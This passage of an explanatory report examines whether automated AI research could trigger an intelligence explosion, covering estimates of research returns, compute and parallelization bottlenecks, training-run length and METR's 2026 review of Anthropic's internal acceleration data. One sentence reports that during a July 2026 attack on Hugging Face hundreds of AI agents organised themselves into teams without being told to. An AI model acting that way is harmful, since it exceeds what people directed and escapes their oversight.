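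| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

In Ho and Whitfill's third subfield, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only their interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant of the three subfields, so this result supports an explosion more strongly than one interval in three would suggest, but it is one estimate from one method.

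Chan and colleagues describe several weaknesses in the data. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is wrong. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which can make software progress look faster than it was. The value of r may therefore be lower once the number of chips is fixed.

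Other omissions lower the estimates. Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they miss improvements from later training and from giving models better tools. They also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. It is unknown whether r is similar for both kinds of efficiency.

Finally, economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, so there is no evidence that they still hold when a workforce grows a thousandfold in two years.

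### Why efficiency may be the limit

In the usual model, research is a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

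Neither is enough alone. Suppose that efficiency improves without limit but AI can do only a share α of the tasks. People still have to do the rest, and research output cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what human researchers would produce without AI and σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is then about 6 times what people could produce by themselves, and if it can do 90% of them, about 370 times. If extra work on one task cannot make up for any shortfall on another, σ is 0 and the limits are only 2 and 10.

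In the opposite case, AI becomes able to do more and more tasks but needs just as much computing power to run. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 5,000 more would then have the equivalent of at most 6,000, however capable its AI becomes. When the AI learns a new task, the company has to take computing power away from the old tasks to run it on the new one.

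An explosion therefore needs two returns above 1. The efficiency return is the ordinary r, applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by human work doubles when cumulative research doubles, and he estimates it at 3.45.

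To get the second number, he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and credits 46% of that growth to better software. He then assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. He gets that 60% by fitting a curve to only 15 METR tasks, the ones that took people more than four hours. When he includes every task of more than one hour, the figure drops to 30%. The capability return would then be about 1.4, which is much lower but still above 1.

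Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. The results were:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The figure does show that the published evidence is nearly useless for deciding whether an explosion would happen.

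The finding about efficiency is more informative, because a chart of AI systems completing increasingly long tasks measures only the kind of progress that already looks fast enough. A forecaster would learn more from the cost of running a system of fixed ability, adjusted for cheaper chips.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it is too optimistic if experiments are a bottleneck. It is too pessimistic if AI develops better judgement than any human researcher, because the model counts this only as an efficiency gain on existing tasks. In the model, people also keep some share of the work forever, so it cannot describe full automation.

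### How strong the loop is now

Research at AI companies is only partly automated, so a more immediate question is how far today's loop is from sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that applies at any stage. Under full automation, research effort doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. While people still do part of the work, it grows by less. If each doubling of efficiency adds e doublings of research effort, progress accelerates when

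r × e > 1

and full automation is the case in which e equals 1.

Cunningham and colleagues divide e into two steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive. They measure capability on Epoch's index and calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

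To see how such a threshold arises, suppose r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency adds four points to the index (both numbers are only for illustration). The next doubling then takes 1.78 times as much research as the last. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, four points make research 1.75 times as productive, so the next doubling takes almost exactly as long as the last. If each point raises it by 9%, research becomes only 1.41 times as productive, and the next doubling takes about a quarter longer.

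On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out reaching that threshold in the near future. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress, and the 9% is an estimate of part of that effect.

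Naam is much more pessimistic. Using the same paper's model, he concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a 9% gain per point and a 15% threshold imply a factor of only about 1.7. If we keep the 15% threshold, his estimate implies that each extra point raises research productivity by only 1.5–3%. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5 on the index. That difference would make researchers 4.3 times as productive at 9% a point, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as productive on Naam's estimate. These forecasts differ enough that we should be able to tell from good records inside AI companies which is closer.

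Naam's estimate fits his other evidence, such as the short real-world tasks that AI can do reliably at OpenAI. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

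Progress can accelerate even when each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before, as in the example where r is 1.4 and the increase is 64%. A fully automated loop slows down only if the research needed more than doubles with each doubling of efficiency. Garicano and Imas are right that ideas are getting harder to find, but Eth and Davidson would agree, because every estimate of r already accounts for this.

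Spending can also form a feedback loop. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening inside AI companies already. In their equations, the strength of this loop adds to that of the software loop, so the total could exceed 1 even if software alone reached only 0.6. The resulting acceleration would not count as software-driven, and it would be slower because companies would have to wait for new chips and data centres.

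### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues calculate what happens after AI takes over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop that still includes many people, so both can be right. If r is 1.4 and each doubling of efficiency now adds 0.43 doublings of research effort, the loop's strength is 0.6 today and would be 1.4 once research was fully automated.

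Naam's number is harder to reconcile with an r of 1.4 in the same way. For both to be right, doubling efficiency would have to raise research effort by only about 5–10%, even though AI already writes most of the companies' code. That is possible if writing code never limited research, but otherwise r must be well below 1.4.

Estimates of r depend mostly on how fast software improves and how fast research inputs grow. The next table divides the first rate by the second. The first column uses rates from the literature, including the 2.5-fold average that Tadepalli settles on and a tenfold estimate from 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which covers every stage of development. The last column also counts the computing power used in experiments as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do in one version of their estimate.

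| Gain in software efficiency per year | r if inputs grow 2.4-fold a year (staff only) | r if inputs grow 3.2-fold a year (staff and experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 6.3-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The top row implies that research would slow down soon after people stop expanding it, while the bottom row implies an explosion. Counting experiments as an input lowers the 2.5-fold row from just above 1 to below 1 and the 3.2-fold row to about 1, but the rows with the two fastest rates stay well above 1. The rates measure different things. The lowest includes only improvements that help equally at any scale, and the highest apply to training, not to running a finished model.

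The remaining difference is whether a large jump in ability would let AI find ideas that no number of weaker systems would have found. If it would, a model based on the number of researchers understates how much automated research speeds itself up. Ord similarly notes that models in which only efficiency improves describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats them as something like a lower bound, because a company could also direct its automated researchers towards making AI smarter whenever that would bring greater gains.

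### Accelerations that run out

A loop that is strong enough today can weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that are both necessary for training, where AI is good at improving only one. If each process accounts for half the cost, making one ten times cheaper reduces the total to 55% of what it was, and making it free reduces the total only to 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Progress can also stall when a process is near its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

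The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become superhuman at making training more efficient, where a program can check the result, while hardly improving at work that is difficult to check. The software loop would still sustain itself, because it needs only the skills used to improve algorithms. Most other work would change much less. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say that they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

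Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time, because researchers have to design a change, train or adjust a model and put it to work. He calls this the generation time. The standard equations leave it out and treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain went back into research at once. Ord proves that, however large the gain from each round, AI ability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

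In the example with r at 1.4 and a first doubling of six months, the twelfth doubling takes three weeks and the twentieth takes four days. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can now last three months or more. To keep up this pace, AI would need much faster training, or ways of improving a model without retraining it, long before the twentieth doubling. An AI can rewrite in seconds the software that connects it to its tools, but Ord expects such improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

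Ord's results weaken the case for a mathematical singularity much more than the case for a rapid takeoff. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate of some ability rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, many economic models would imply a singularity, but Ord shows that a curve with no singularity fits the same figures.

He finds it plausible that growth would pass through several phases. It would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened each round of research, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter. It would level off only when AI approached some ceiling. If the shortest possible round took a month and each round doubled efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year of the fast phase, even though the growth rate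 had stopped rising.

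## What could hold automated research back

In most of the calculations so far, AI labour can replace anything else that research needs. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped correct Hoffmann's formula, thinks this misrepresents how technology advances. In an interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, he said that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

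AI research needs fewer kinds of input than a whole economy, but it still needs chips for experiments and time to train each new model. It also includes tasks that AI may do badly, and someone has to divide the work among millions of automated researchers. Any of these could hold back the loop even if r is above 1.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most ideas in AI by training models, which takes chips. In a software-driven explosion, the workforce grows while the number of chips stays fixed, so each researcher can run fewer experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

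When the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, for instance because researchers choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. When it is below 1, extra researchers soon have little to do. The usual formula, with labour L and compute K given equal weight and an elasticity of σ, is

research output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how output changes when labour grows and compute stays the same. The rows for 1 and 0 use the values that the formula approaches.

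| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the loop. If the elasticity is above 1, whether an explosion occurs depends on r, as before. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

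They also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected yearly figures on staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple comparison of the two trends gives an elasticity of 2.58.

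Their second calculation counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, because a trial on a tiny network may reveal little about how a method will work in a huge one. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

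The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year. It came from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Using a fixed ratio assumes that each company ran the equivalent of one third of a full-size experiment a year, however expensive such experiments became. If companies ran fewer as the price rose, the estimate near zero is too low. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

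The high estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. If raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate fell to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. A different way of calculating compute prices gave 0.89. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible.

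The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If they do, more efficient software would not solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute a given experiment needs but raises the effective size of the largest models by the same factor. Moving chips to experiments would not help for long either, since experiments already use about a third of the power used for AI.

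Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed saving doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because much of the past gain in efficiency came from changes such as the transformer, whose benefits are small in small models.

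Chan and colleagues also argue that automation could bring large gains because AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked a tenth as fast. That is probably true, but the effect need not be symmetrical, so a company that is badly short of researchers today can still gain little from adding a million more. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula implies that losing nine tenths of the labour cuts output by 82%, while multiplying labour by ten raises output by only 82%.

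Of the possible limits, this one seems the most likely to prevent a software-driven explosion altogether. Even if it did, a slower acceleration that also involved more chips would be possible.

### The work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the parts that take 90 of them. If it does those parts ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If it does them a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over 10 days, because the other 10 have not changed. In general, if a share s of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes k times as fast, then

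overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If 10% of the work can't be sped up, making the rest 10 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3, and making it 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 9.9. The overall speed-up can never exceed 10. Gene Amdahl made this argument about computer programs in 1967. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives an example in which 5% of the work can't be sped up, which limits the overall speed-up to 20.

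A limit of ten still allows a rapid takeoff, but it would cap the acceleration. Once AI did its share of the work almost instantly, further improvements to AI would hardly raise the pace of research, which would start to fall again as new ideas became harder to find.

The obvious reply is that the share will fall below 10%. Each time it halves, the maximum speed-up doubles, so a fall from 10% to 1% would raise the limit from 10 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Tom Davidson and others find conditions under which fast enough automation leads to an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Their result covers hardware research as well as software research, but it is a mathematical result about what could happen. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will prove difficult or how much they will matter.

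Patel has argued that the difficult share could disappear quickly. In an essay quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, he compares AI research with mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI did so well because it is extraordinarily persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects it to find many easy improvements in AI research in the same way. As in mathematics, developers can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice.

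He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and doesn't need to stop at night or at weekends, so one automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work each week. This is roughly right, since working ten times as fast for 168 hours instead of 40 gives a factor of 42. But the speedup applies only to thinking and coding. If an experiment takes a week to run, a faster researcher still has to wait a week for the result.

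The need to wait for experiments also weakens the comparison. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, whereas testing a new training method takes chips and may give a noisy answer that doesn't hold for larger models. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is even harder to check. A bad research direction can look promising for months, and nobody learns what the abandoned alternatives would have produced. Models designed poor evaluations for METR, which suggests that their research taste lags behind their coding.

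Taste can be partly checked, though. A developer can describe two past ideas to a model, ask which worked better and compare the answer with what happened. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI is sometimes more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Choosing between existing ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, but it is a part of taste that developers can train directly.

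If research taste is the last skill to be automated, the limit on the pace of research could disappear suddenly. A company's research might be held to ten times its old pace for a year because people still had to choose every direction, then speed up greatly within months of training a system that chose as well as they did. Patel's comparison makes that plausible. The record in mathematics cannot show when it would happen, or whether practice on problems with known answers would be enough to train such a system.

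### Dividing research among millions of agents

More researchers speed up research only if they can do different useful things at the same time. The economist Phil Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to identify, build and test each change, probably over several rounds. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that the standard growth models have no such limit. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

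Naam examined this assumption in October 2026 by comparing the models with experiments on teams of AI agents. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so 100 agents would achieve 100 times as much as one. With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, they would achieve 630 times as much. Naam finds far smaller gains in solving harder problems. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the team adds the same amount. Going from one agent to 100 takes 6.6 doublings and going to a billion takes 30, so the gain from a billion agents would be only about 4.5 times the gain from 100.

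Returns like these would stop the loop from accelerating. A company with a million agents is about 20 doublings from a single agent. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run two million, but the extra doubling raises research output by only about 5%. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 64% more research than the last, as it does when r is 1.4 in the simple model, that doubling will take over one and a half times as long. Ordinary diminishing returns, in which output rises as some power of the number of agents, are much less restrictive. Even so, with an exponent of 0.2, doubling output takes 32 times as many agents.

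Naam acknowledges that the experiments are imperfect and fewer than he would like, and he expects to revise his view as more appear. He accepts that large teams can solve many separate problems faster, but he doubts that millions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He expects the loop would need such breakthroughs to become self-sustaining.

λ describes the speed of software progress, not the difficulty of the hardest problem a team can solve. A thousand agents might be barely better than ten at solving a single deep problem but still find far more small savings in a training program. Naam's curves therefore understate the value of a larger workforce if AI progress consists mostly of many modest improvements, as Patel's argument assumes, but they are more accurate if it depends on a few conceptual advances.

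Experiments with small teams of AI agents also suggest caution. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes how researchers compared single agents with five kinds of team, using four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning. With the same compute, the single agent almost always did at least as well. The researchers attribute this to information lost when agents pass work to one another. Teams did better when the text contained many errors, and they helped weaker models more.

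Equal compute is a fair basis for comparing costs, but it leaves out time. According to Naam, around 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once. Over 88 hours, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent. The result shows that a very large team can do something extraordinary, but finding out what the last 9,000 agents contributed would require running the same task with smaller teams.

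The returns to larger teams may also improve. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent systems were just elaborate prompts and predicted that this would change, which it has begun to do. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other and rewards for reaching goals together. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents formed teams and divided up the work without anyone telling them to. Curves measured on older systems may therefore underestimate the returns to larger teams, although groups of similar agents may be prone to groupthink.

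Trammell, who builds growth models himself, accepts that there is a limit at any given time but argues that research can raise it. Automated researchers start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records immediately, so replacing people with AI might bring a large one-off improvement in coordination. Today's copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, which future training could reduce. What happens in the long run depends on how fast such improvements come:

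- If they keep up with the growing workforce, the standard result holds and there is an explosion whenever r is above 1.
- If they come more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, there is still an explosion, though a slower one.
- If they are only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which of these describes AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit moves. This test would be more informative than Naam's comparison because it would measure progress on AI research itself.

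### The time it takes to train a model

A large training run can last three months, so if automated research needed a new run for every improvement, it would get only four rounds a year, however fast the researchers worked. Progress at ten times today's pace would then require each round to produce two and a half years' worth of advances.

The length of a training run is partly a choice, however. A company with fixed chips can start early and train for longer, or wait for better algorithms and train for less time. If software efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, then the effective compute of a run that lasts a time T and ends on a given date is proportional to

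T · e^(−gT)

The first factor is the computing time, and the second is the loss from starting with older software. Their product is largest when T equals 1/g. At threefold growth a year, the best run length is about 11 months. If software improved at ten times that pace, the best length would be about 33 days, because a longer run would have started with badly outdated methods. A one-month run would then produce a model with twice the effective compute of a three-month run that used the same chips and finished on the same day.

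Training time should therefore shrink as research accelerates, at least for a while. The calculation leaves out the time developers need to prepare and test a model. A training run also cannot become arbitrarily short, because its steps have to happen in order. Trammell makes the same point about many experiments. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one.

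A company can also improve a model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues suggest repeated post-training, which means further reinforcement learning or other adjustments to a finished model. This can take much less time than a full training run, and developers could use the improved model in the next round immediately. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling for reinforcement learning, which suggests the gains from repeated post-training eventually run out. A company might therefore make several quick improvements and then have to wait for a new base model.

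Training time is unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion, since large gains every month would still fit years of progress into one year. It is a much stronger objection to takeoffs that last hours or days, unless AI can become far more capable without retraining. Shorter runs would also ease the shortage of compute for experiments. If a leading model took one month to train instead of three on the same chips, a full-size experiment would use a third as much compute, and researchers could run three times as many.

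## What has been measured inside AI companies

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rely on public data, although the research takes place inside a few companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much AI had contributed to any acceleration. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

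### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and forecasts for future models. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic withheld only a few items that it considered too sensitive.

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index, which Anthropic calculates for every model it builds. The data include three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since around October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made roughly as much progress on benchmarks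 in one year as it had in the previous two.

METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's use of compute was already growing every year under the old trend, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR is confident that this was not the cause. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic makes progress in one year that would have taken two at the old rate, AI is responsible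 for about 0.8 of the extra year.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, which is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments will soon hold back automated research. But METR is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

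### How far to trust the figure

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

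Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, though the critics cited no specific error. In METR's favour, its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

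The published part of the analysis is fairly robust. METR repeated it with different statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks and models, and almost every version gave a figure near two. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae (*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer, unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

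Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently because Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without seeing that evidence.

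The result also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than Anthropic's in those years, the index estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares its models with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up or had tuned its models less closely to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations left the chance of an explosion very uncertain, expected public data to weaken the result but was convinced after checking it.

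All these figures come from tasks that are easy to grade, so they may exaggerate progress in messier work. They can also miss progress. METR notes that AI's improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### What Anthropic's staff and records add

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development on models, up from almost nothing in February. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from start to finish after a general instruction, with people supervising. Claude also did large parts of the work under closer direction in about 90% of research and development. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, but none worked completely autonomously.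 Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the percentages are not independent measurements.

The 26% would not explain a large acceleration by itself. If those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and Claude now did them without any help, the same staff would get only 1.35 times as much done. Most of the gain must come from the much larger share of work that people and Claude do together. Staff likewise told METR in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarizes METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

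Staff estimates of their own productivity are far higher. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

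People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in useful output. In a separate survey of AI use, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of the work. If Anthropic's employees are thinking of coding speed when they report a twelvefold gain, their research may have improved much less.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, made an estimate from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good and as concise as the code people used to write, as Kwa (2026) assumes, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job. Kwa gives the estimate as a personal view, and others at METR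 disagree with it.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to argue that doubling progress may require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra now works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which grows through more physical compute and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while physical compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds of the progress, the factor is 2.5. She estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, then extends the range down to 2 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

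Better software requires experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that both matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If AI speeds up labour while experiment compute grows as it would have anyway, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help from AI to stay at the new pace. Anthropic has already been progressing quickly for months. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps 10, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

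A tenfold speed-up of labour means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading, coding and meetings out of every day, which is different from having ten times as many employees. Redwood Research describes a test for such claims in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold speed-up is real if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its staff do four hours of work in every hour. Earlier in 2026, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up.

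The estimate is very sensitive to the first number. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to other values for the acceleration, assuming AI caused all of it. The ranges cover cases where software previously contributed between half and two thirds of progress.

| Overall progress, relative to the old pace | Software progress | Labour speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
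| 1.4 times (Ord's reading) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The square-root rule, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, matters just as much. If the elasticity were 2, doubling software progress would take only 3.3 times the labour, and tripling it would take 6.1 times. At 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double it. So if AI has sped up Anthropic's software progress by 2.5 times or more by adding labour, compute for experiments cannot be as tight a bottleneck as an elasticity of 0.5 implies. AI may also have saved compute directly, for example by making experiments more efficient, in which case the labour speed-up would be smaller than Cotra calculates.

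Anthropic's automation figures suggest that tenfold is too high. If Claude hardly helped with 10% of the work in August, and that work used to take 10% of researchers' time, the speed-up could not reach tenfold unless everything else took no time at all. Researchers can partly get around this limit by shifting towards work that Claude does well, and Anthropic's internal models have improved since August. Cotra notes that her figure matches the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but this adds little support if those reports are as weak as METR thinks.

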